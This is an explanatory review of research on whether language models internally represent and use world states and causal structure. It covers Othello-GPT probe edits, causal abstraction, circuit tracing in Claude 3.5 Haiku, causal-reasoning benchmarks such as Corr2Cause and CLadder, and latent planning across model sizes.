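To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. If the network uses the board to choose moves, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Both groups counted the network's top predictions that were illegal on the altered board and the legal moves that were missing from those predictions.

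| Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, position reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, position unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

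The unreachable positions matter most for the three views. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the training data cannot have linked them with any next move. The network still predicted the right moves, which suggests that it encodes how legal moves depend on the board and can apply this to new boards. That is explanatory structure, at least for this one dependency. It may not require much generalisation, though, because whether a move is legal depends on short lines of discs, and each line could have appeared in training even if the whole board never did.

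The edits worked only because Li and colleagues made them in several layers. When they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer often changed it back, because it still received information from activations they had not edited. Their best results came from editing five layers in succession. In their later paper on world models, they compare the board to notes on scratch paper that several layers write and read. So a network may still use a variable even if editing it at a single layer has no effect.

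### Many local rules

The experiments do not show how the network computes the state of the board, but part of the process is simple. A square is empty if its token has not yet appeared in the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information forward. A probe for empty squares was 77% accurate before these heads and 99% accurate after them.

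The colours of the discs are harder. Researchers who reverse-engineered the network in 2024 found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a rule might assign B4 to that player. This is often right, but it can fail if the opponent holds the rest of the row. Other rules can correct the mistake, and the combined result is usually accurate. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but they thought a collection of rules was the better explanation.

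Othello-GPT's encoding of how the board depends on past moves may be much less explanatory than its encoding of how legal moves depend on the board. If the rules of Othello changed so that discs no longer flipped along diagonals, a program with a single procedure for flipping discs would need one change, whereas a network with separate rules for each part of the board would need many.

The network may also have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 endgames, the predictions still followed the edit, with an average of only 0.11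 errors. The network seems to use the board alongside shortcuts, which may also help to explain why networks that encode so much of the board had poor inductive bias scores.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1%. When small, medium and large versions of each model were trained on only 20,000 games, the larger versions made fewer errors. Earlier training on ordinary language did not generally help and often made the results worse.

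Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear function could closely map one model's activations onto another's. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided, but it does not involve editing the models' representation of the board. They took the activations from the final layer, where a network computes its prediction. Two models that predict the same legal moves might have similar activations there even if they computed those moves differently. The study therefore shows that larger models learn the task from less data, but not that they make more use of a board representation.

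### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello edits test one variable at a time. Causal abstraction is a more general method that tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, which researchers write as a structural causal model. It requires a way to translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. If A is the algorithm, N is the network and τ is the translation, then for every allowed edit i to the network there must be a corresponding edit ω(i) to the algorithm such that

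τ(result of N after edit i) = result of A after edit ω(i)

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and then running the algorithm with it.

If a network carries out the same algorithm as the circuit of three matching gates described earlier, swapping the activations that correspond to a gate should change the network's answer exactly as swapping the gate's value changes the circuit's output.

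Geiger and colleagues recount that in a network trained on the same task as this circuit, no set of individual units corresponded to the gates. The gates appeared only after the researchers rotated the activations, that is, described the same points with new axes. In the usual procedure, a program searches for the rotation. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates between the activations for two inputs, rotates the activations back and lets the network finish its calculation. It then adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers agree with the algorithm's more often. The final score is the share of swaps on new examples for which the two answers agree.

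### When any network matches any algorithm

The search can also use translations other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that meet a few conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every possible output. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

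The proof uses the fact that, if every input has its own pattern of activations, an unlimited translation can identify the input from the pattern and look up what the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the translation and is no evidence about how the network normally reaches its answers.

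This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". They compared the models with an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. Using a flexible nonlinear translation, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also matched it, less closely, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

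The simplest reply to this objection is to allow only linear translations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the flexible translation scored nearly 100% throughout. Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causally relevant variable in nonlinear form. But Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot justify the linear restriction formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear translation can learn part of the task.

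Another reply is to test whether a match generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the translation and a different set to test it, the score was low. If the translation had corresponded to the model's own variable for the order of the names, the score should not have depended on which names were used. Researchers also cannot always find a perfect match when one exists. For one algorithm in a related task, even the flexible translation did no better than chance.

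Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and count every such match as an implementation of the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they don't think every implementation is a good explanation. In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. For instance, if a network compares prices using a general variable for size, it should also handle prices in an unfamiliar currency. They note that theorems such as Richens and Everitt's likewise set no limit on how complicated a translation it might take to find the causal model inside an agent.

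The objection is weaker against the Othello experiments. The Othello researchers trained their probes only to read the board, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their translations to produce the desired answers after a swap. The Othello researchers then found that changing what the probes read also changed the model's moves. They chose the strength of the edits and which layers to edit, but those choices gave them far less freedom than a nonlinear translation with many adjustable weights.

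### The preeclampsia case

Othello-GPT is tiny and was trained on only one game. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for intermediate variables in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name another symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions.

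Lindsey and colleagues built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features and used it to trace how the model reached its answer. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, but more weakly.

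They then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The change in the answer is good evidence that the model used an intermediate variable for preeclampsia in this case. It is more important than the change in the symptom features, because this method guarantees in advance that an edit will have some effects on other features.

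The experiment is weaker evidence that the model encodes what causes what, because a network containing only associations could produce the same outcome. In such a network, the connection between each pair of related medical terms would have a strength but no direction. The patient's symptoms would activate "preeclampsia", which would activate "visual disturbances". Suppressing "preeclampsia" would then weaken "visual disturbances" and leave the gallbladder terms as the strongest alternative.

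A test of asymmetry could distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a group of patients have the disease. The disease blurs vision in 40% of those who have it, and 5% of the others have blurred vision for other reasons. Some eye drops also blur vision, whether or not the patient has the disease.

| Question | Model that encodes the direction | Network of associations |
|---|---|---|
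| Chance of blurred vision if the patient has the disease | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance of the disease if the patient reports blurred vision | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Chance of the disease if eye drops have blurred the patient's vision | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Researchers could give a model two versions of a case that differ only in whether eye drops caused the blurred vision. The disease features should be weaker in the version with eye drops. Swapping the values of those features between the versions should then swap the model's answers. The reverse test should give a different result, because curing the disease would make blurred vision less likely, but treating the blurred vision would not cure the disease.

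Activating the features for a symptom and checking whether the disease features respond would not be enough to tell whether the model represents causes or only correlations. A doctor who understands the causes also infers diseases from symptoms, so the disease features should respond in either case. The result would also depend on which layers the features are in, since information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

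Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is more precise than the medical one, though it does not test causal direction either. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". When they replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Replacement is a stricter test than suppression because it has to produce one particular new answer, whereas suppression only shows that a variable matters and lets the second-best answer take over. A similar test in the medical case would replace preeclampsia with a third disease that the model had not considered, which should make it ask about that disease's symptoms.

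Another of the medical examples was less clear. A man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The features for heart failure received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as expected. The features for a blocked artery also contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that such variables exist, but not how often the model relies on them.

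### Readable from the start but hard to steer

None of these experiments compared the use of a variable across a wide range of model sizes. Xun (2026) attempted this in *Lagged Coupling* with six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested each model at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four types of task, such as giving the right answer despite distracting cues.

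Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the correct answer from the model's activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers were much worse at that point. The largest model's answers started at an AUROC of 0.524 and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

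Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations, measured how much this favoured the correct answer, and did the same with random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the average effect of a random one. Four of the other five effects were negative and came in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive and came in the largest model at step 8,000, but it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 effects would fall more than two standard deviations from the average by chance alone.

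Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it becomes causally effective, and that this delay does not shrink in larger models. The delay showed no clear trend with model size, but the test could easily have missed variables that the models use, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

Each edit changed only one place in the network, and in Othello-GPT, later layers could undo such an edit. A probe's direction also may not be the one the rest of the network uses. Suppose a model stores the same variable in two coordinates but uses only the second. A probe that relied on the first would be perfectly accurate, yet adding its direction, (1, 0), would not affect the model's output. Xun acknowledges that more elaborate edits might work, but argues that the simplest edit is the fairest way to compare models of different sizes.

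The strength of the edit is also hard to compare, because the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training in the largest model. An edit of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical value at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that other strengths made no difference where the effect was null, but the measurements were too noisy to rule out small effects in the larger models. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, while a random direction typically had an effect of about 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the one with 12 billion. Xun treats effects smaller than the typical effect of a random direction as unresolved.

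It is also unclear what the probes detected. At step 1,000 the models were less than 1% of the way through training, and the tasks involved simple contrasts in the form of the answer. The probes may have picked up a surface property of the prompt that was present before the models had learned anything relevant. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, as it was for Othello-GPT, but the earliest models in the study had already trained for 1,000 steps. If the variables were surface properties, there would be no particular reason for the models to use them, and the results would not apply to variables such as a diagnosis or the state of a board.

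Xun preregistered two hypotheses, one about how the onset of control changes with model size and the other about how control develops during training. The results for both were indeterminate. The estimated effect of size was positive, but its confidence interval ran from −0.60 to +0.87, so the effect could go in either direction. A repeat of the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family of open models, gave similar but weaker results, and the rules Xun had set beforehand allowed only a "weak" verdict from so few sizes. A more informative study of size would edit several layers at once, as in the Othello work, and use variables that an untrained network does not already contain.

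## Whether causal knowledge from text is recited or inferred

A language model that describes mountain air as colder may be repeating one of the many sentences that state this, or it may be inferring it from other things it encodes. Because the answer is the same either way, researchers can only tell recitation from inference with evidence from the model's activations or with questions on which the two would lead to different answers. Most studies so far have tested models' answers.

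### The causal parrots argument

Observational data alone do not determine what would happen under an intervention, so it is puzzling that models trained on text can answer causal questions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) explains this by pointing out that people have already written down what causes what. A model can learn that "Does altitude affect temperature?" goes with "yes" in the same way that it learns that "doctors" goes with "nurses". *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević et al., 2022) earlier called these patterns "correlations on top of causation".

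The formal version uses two structural causal models, one of the world (M₁) and one of the text about it (M₂). M₂ is a meta structural causal model with respect to M₁ if the observational distribution of M₂ contains the answers to questions about interventions in M₁.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that M₁ contains the equation T = 15 − 6.5A + U, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, A is the altitude in kilometres and U is the effect of weather, which averages zero. Moving a thermometer from sea level to two kilometres lowers its expected reading from 15 to 2 degrees, but cooling it with ice does not change its altitude.

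M₂ describes how passages about thermometers come to be written. Its variables are the question a passage raises and the answer it gives, which depends on what the writer knows about M₁. Suppose a collection of text contains these passages:

| Question raised | Passages that answer "yes" | Passages that answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Would carrying the thermometer uphill lower its reading? | 970 | 30 |
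| Would cooling the thermometer raise its altitude? | 20 | 980 |

A model that learns only how often each answer follows each question will give "yes" a probability of 0.97 for the first question and 0.02 for the second. Both probabilities are correct for interventions in M₁, although the model has only observed M₂. But if a prompt described a planet where air gets warmer with altitude, the same frequencies would give the wrong answer.

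Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and stating it minimised the training error. They concede that a full proof is probably infeasible. The condition about training error does not separate recitation from inference, since a correct inference could also minimise the error, so the dispute is over whether the fact itself has to be in the text.

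Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, base a similar conclusion on how models generate text. A language model predicts each word from all the earlier words, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes alone. In their example, rain wets the ground and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk, but a language model still takes the word "rained" as input. The argument is weak because a network can learn to ignore an input, and one can write any probability distribution, including a causal model's, as a product of conditional probabilities in word order. More usefully, they point out that some prompts in earlier studies included information about the correct causal relations, which inflated the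 models' scores.

### Learning from other people's experiments

The main reply is that text contains more than observational data. It includes reports of experiments, accounts of fixing bugs, corrections of earlier mistakes and discussions of what would have happened otherwise. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

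One study tested whether a network could learn to experiment by imitating an expert, without acting during training. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of dependencies. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the best way to raise E was to change either D or a variable that affected E through D. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than rules based on correlations.

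Explanations helped in a harder task. In some training episodes, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not indicate which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape when the unusual colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects. Networks trained on explanations about colour or texture chose the object that was unusual in that property instead.

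Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant property was always one of two, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could handle the new property only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Both sides therefore agree that text supplies causal information that observations alone lack. They disagree about whether a model can infer more than the individual facts it was trained on. The five-variable network did, but it trained on many well-designed experiments with few variables and no feedback loops. Chinchilla's success depended on a carefully chosen prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues did not compare it with smaller models. These results show that passive training does not rule out causal inference, but they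 do not show what the networks encoded, because they concern only actions and answers.

### Questions that recitation cannot answer

A test can prevent recitation by using invented variables. Zečević and colleagues told models that one made-up thing causes another, which causes a third, and asked whether the first causes the third. They also asked about unconnected pairs, for which the answer is no. GPT-4 got all six questions with made-up words right, and GPT-3 got none. No text could have contained these facts, but the rule that causes form chains is common in text, so the test requires only a familiar kind of inference. Simple scoring can also be misleading, since some older models scored 75% on a related test with letters as variables by answering "yes" to every question.

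Another way to tell recitation from inference is to reverse a familiar effect, as on the planet where air gets warmer with altitude. The premises then imply a different answer from the stored fact, and a model that recites will give the answer that matches the stored fact.

A stricter test gives the model only correlations and requires it to work out what follows about causes. If A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, both must be causes of C, assuming there are no hidden causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlated. If instead A and B are correlated, but the correlation disappears once C is known, all three arrangements from the barometer example are possible, with C in place of the pressure. "A causes C" is true in only one of them, so it does not follow.

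Corr2Cause is a collection of more than 200,000 problems that test whether a model can infer causes from correlations. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) motivates the collection by arguing that a model with this skill would learn much more from the same text, because text often mentions which events occur together but does not state every causal relation.

### Corr2Cause scores before and after reasoning training

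The usual score on Corr2Cause is F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of valid conclusions it identifies. Accuracy is less informative because only about 15% of the proposed conclusions are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) recounts that early models did poorly on the collection's problems. Fine-tuning on these problems greatly improved some models, but the improvement was fragile. The F1 score of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when the experimenters paraphrased the problems, and that of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables. Neither change affects the logic, so the models had probably learned the wording of the problems.

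Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. Their prompts described a standard procedure for finding causes. The steps are to identify which variables are directly linked, find cases like the one where A and B both cause C, work out any other causal directions that follow, and check the proposed conclusion. The researchers put these steps in either one prompt or four separate ones.

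| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 with four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | – |
| GPT-4 (from the original benchmark study) | 29.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

This is good evidence that reasoning models can draw causal conclusions from premises that do not state them. It does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because GPT-4 received different prompts and the newer models' prompts spelled out the procedure. DeepSeek also trained the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 differently, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of size. The scores measure answers, and a model that follows a procedure in its prompt need not have stored that procedure or any causal facts in its weights.

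### Shortcuts in a popular benchmark

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, covers associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A program generates each question, which describes a small causal system, gives some probabilities and requires a yes-or-no answer. Early models scored slightly above chance, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. Because the program can generate new questions, this improvement seemed hard to attribute to memorisation.

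Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the question generator leaves patterns that a model can learn instead of causal reasoning. Many questions first give the probability of X with and without Y, then ask whether an intervention on Y would make X more likely. Comparing the two probabilities almost always yields the right answer, so a model that mistakes correlation for causation will still score well. A simple classifier trained on surface features of the questions reached 87% on average.

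Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All scored above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The largest model improved no faster than the smallest, as one might expect if the models were learning simple patterns. CLadder questions have been public for years, so newer commercial models may have learned the same patterns in training.

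Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions. Without the description of the causal system, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that the accuracy of a model reasoning correctly should have dropped to 50%, but this standard is too strict when only one number is missing. If the remaining probability is 0.9, the missing one is probably lower, so a sensible reasoner would guess that it is. If the missing numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, such guesses would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy with all the probabilities removed is harder to explain this way.

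Leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that success on CLadder does not carry over. However, their simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench also has shortcuts. It would also be surprising if models that produce new mathematical proofs could not make short counterfactual inferences, and a mismatch between the questions' format and how the models read them could partly explain the low scores. The study is strong evidence that CLadder scores are unreliable, but weaker evidence that current models cannot reason about causes. It did not examine the models' representations.

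### Model size when every dependency is given

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, made a more controlled comparison of model sizes, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They generated random causal systems with ten variables and put every dependency and probability in the prompt. No text contains the answers, so the models had to calculate them. An answer counted only if it matched the true probabilities to within 0.01. Some models received reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after written reasoning, and others learned to answer directly.

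In this setting, questions about intervention are easier than questions about association. In the barometer example, a solver can ignore a fall in the reading if someone forced it, but after a natural fall the solver has to work out how likely low pressure is.

Reinforcement learning gave better results than training to answer directly on both kinds of question, but only in the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely reasoned successfully before reinforcement learning, and afterwards it answered without reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model did better when asked to reason, without either kind of training, than when trained to answer directly. Counterfactual questions were harder, and when models were trained and tested on them, reinforcement learning did not beat training to answer directly at any size.

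Reinforcement learning also reduced mistakes in the larger models' written work, such as treating an intervention as an observation. Size therefore helped these models use dependencies in the prompt, whereas Clarke and colleagues found similar learning rates on CLadder. The experiment does not show that larger models had learned more dependencies from text.

Some of the structure may also be in the written steps rather than in the activations that precede them. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced models' written reasoning on addition problems with random steps. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.4%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. On multiplication, GPT-4's accuracy also fell sharply, from 81.6% to 4.0%. These were mathematical tasks, but the results show why a correct answer after long reasoning is only indirect evidence of what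 a model encodes before it starts writing.

### Recognising causal claims in medical abstracts

To learn a cause from ordinary text, a model has to recognise that the text states one. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT models often reported causes where there were none. The problem could be worse in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models tended to make the opposite mistake and fail to infer a cause that the passage supported. Recent models do well on short passages with one simple cause, but much worse on long passages in which an event has several causes of different strengths.

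*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether models are better at recognising causal statements they saw in training. It used more than 18,000 sentences, counting paraphrases, from the conclusions of abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Half came from abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and half from abstracts published after 2024. The models had to label each sentence as a direct causal claim, a hedged causal claim, a correlation or no relationship, so random guessing would score 25%. All of the seven models except Qwen had trained on the Pile.

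| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy of the answer (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 24.8% | 1.34 |
| Pythia, 7 billion | 25.1% | 1.32 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 23.1% | 1.32 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 17.5% | 1.35 |
| Dolly, 7 billion | 24.0% | 0.91 |
| Dolly, 12 billion | 21.2% | 0.53 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.8% | 0.29 |

Pythia and GPT-J had close to the maximum entropy, meaning they spread their probability almost evenly over the four labels. Qwen usually gave one label a probability above 95% but was right only a third of the time. For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

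Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues measured the models' answers and output probabilities, not their activations, so the experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the models lack a structured representation of causes. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia and Dolly from 2023, and Pythia and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions. The models may have failed because they could not handle multiple-choice questions, and a control task in the same format would have helped check this. The labels were easy to learn. A classifier built on BERT, an older model, reached an F1 score of 0.97 after training on labelled sentences, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues used it to label the newer half of the data. A probe on Pythia's activations might have found the same information.

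Old sentences gave no benefit, which is evidence that exposure alone does not produce reliable recitation. But a sentence that appears once in a very large training set may have little effect on any model, whether or not the model represents causes.

### Training on interventions

If text contains both correlations and reports of experiments, a model's predictions may also depend on which it follows when they conflict. For example, sicker patients may take more of a medicine, so higher doses are correlated with worse health even though the medicine helps. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers on artificial worlds to test whether they would learn the right direction of an effect from intervention data.

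Each world was a structural causal model, usually with 5 to 12 variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. The prompt contained numerical records from the world, and the network had to predict Y after an intervention set X to each of five values. Xun fitted a line to the five predictions. A clear upward slope counted as right, a clear downward slope as reversed, and anything in between as flat. Because the records were random samples, even a perfect analysis of the experimental records would get about 9% of the directions wrong.

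Xun first gave the networks only observational records in the prompt and varied the share of training examples about interventions from none to all. As the share rose, the average size of the predicted effect grew from 0.17 to 0.38, but its direction stayed wrong. The networks had learned from the interventions how large an effect to predict, but they took its direction from the correlation in the prompt.

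Xun then kept all the training examples about interventions and varied the kind of record in the prompt, during both training and testing. Four groups of networks, or arms, had 25 million parameters, and Xun retrained two of them at 0.93 billion:

| Records in the prompt | Parameters | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 25 million | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 25 million | 18 | 13 | 19 |
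| Experiments only | 25 million | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Experiments only, harder curriculum | 25 million | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Observations and experiments | 0.93 billion | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Experiments only | 0.93 billion | 14 | 33 | 3 |

Increasing the number of parameters 37-fold did not remove the reversals. The larger network trained on both kinds of record gave readable answers for only 44 worlds, and it reversed the direction in 32% of them, compared with 38% for the smaller network. For networks trained on experiments alone, the rates were 6% and 8%, about what random sampling would produce.

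However, the larger networks were worse at the task overall. With experiments only, the number of correct directions fell from 41 to 14, mostly because the predictions became flat. Xun used the same number of training steps at both sizes and a lower learning rate for the larger networks, so they may have been undertrained. Only 6 of the worlds that the smaller network reversed were also reversed at the larger size, about as many as expected by chance. The comparison shows that size alone did not solve the problem under this training recipe, but a well-trained larger network might still succeed.

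The 41 right directions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because raising X raised Y in every training world, so a network could do well by always predicting an increase. When Xun tested the networks on causal systems from CLadder, which include both increases and decreases, they predicted an increase in 96% of the cases where the true effect was a decrease. Xun then retrained the smaller networks on worlds with effects in both directions. The network retrained only on experiments learned to identify the direction in worlds like those it had trained on, but it was still biased towards increases on the CLadder systems. The network retrained on both kinds of record learned almost nothing from the experiments.

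Further tests on the small networks showed that observations in the prompt had suppressed an ability the networks already had. A network trained on both kinds of record gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds when Xun removed the observations from its prompt. Adding more experiments did not help. In another comparison, replacing the observations with zeros raised the number of right directions from 16 to 25 out of 33.

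Xun also intervened on the activations, so the study has some bearing on representations. In one run, zeros replaced the observational records. Copying the activations at those positions into a run with the real records almost fully restored the response to the experiments. This worked in early layers, where those activations probably still carry much of the records' content, so the edit may have done little more than delete the observations from the prompt. The result confirms that the observations caused the reversals, but it does not show how the network represents causal direction.

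## Whether internal mechanisms change with size

A larger model that gives better answers may be doing the same thing more accurately, or it may be doing something new. To find out which, researchers trace the circuits in different models and compare them. A circuit is the set of features and connections a model uses to get from its input to its output. Such comparisons are rare because tracing and understanding circuits is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. The most detailed comparison across sizes concerns a small choice in English grammar.

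### Planning one word ahead

People write "an accountant" but "a doctor", so a writer has to know the noun before choosing the article. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this to test whether language models prepare for words they have not yet written. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

They define latent planning by two conditions on a model's internal representation of a future word. The representation must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-in that suits the word (backward planning). For example, a model may encode "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would write "is" before the name of any capital, so this is only forward planning.

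A probe that can predict a future word meets neither condition. In one experiment, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story by introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced those activations, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time.

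The main task used 458 prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each preceded by one completed example. The right article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. All five models answered "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always answered "a". The share of "an" cases answered correctly rose through the middle sizes and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

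A version of the task with numbers makes it less likely that the small models simply failed to work out the noun. If there were five dogs and four went away, "Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. Small models usually chose "are" and then gave the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb. The 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect on this task.

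Size and training both affected the results. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These did slightly better than the instruction-trained models on "a" and "an" but much worse on "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training data explains the difference, since the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction training includes a lot of mathematics.

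### The accountant circuit

Hanna and Ameisen then traced the circuits with simplified copies of the models, like the one Lindsey and colleagues used in the preeclampsia case. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of someone who handles financial records activates features for accounting. The accounting features activate features that promote the word "accountant", and those activate features that promote "an".

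Two experiments tested whether the planned word affects the choice of article. In cases that a model had answered correctly, setting the word's features to zero made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a". In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the same features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", while amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is a default that models learn early, and the planned word matters only when it has to override that default.

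Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they contain at least part of the circuit. When these models failed on "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. The largest model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest had few in either.

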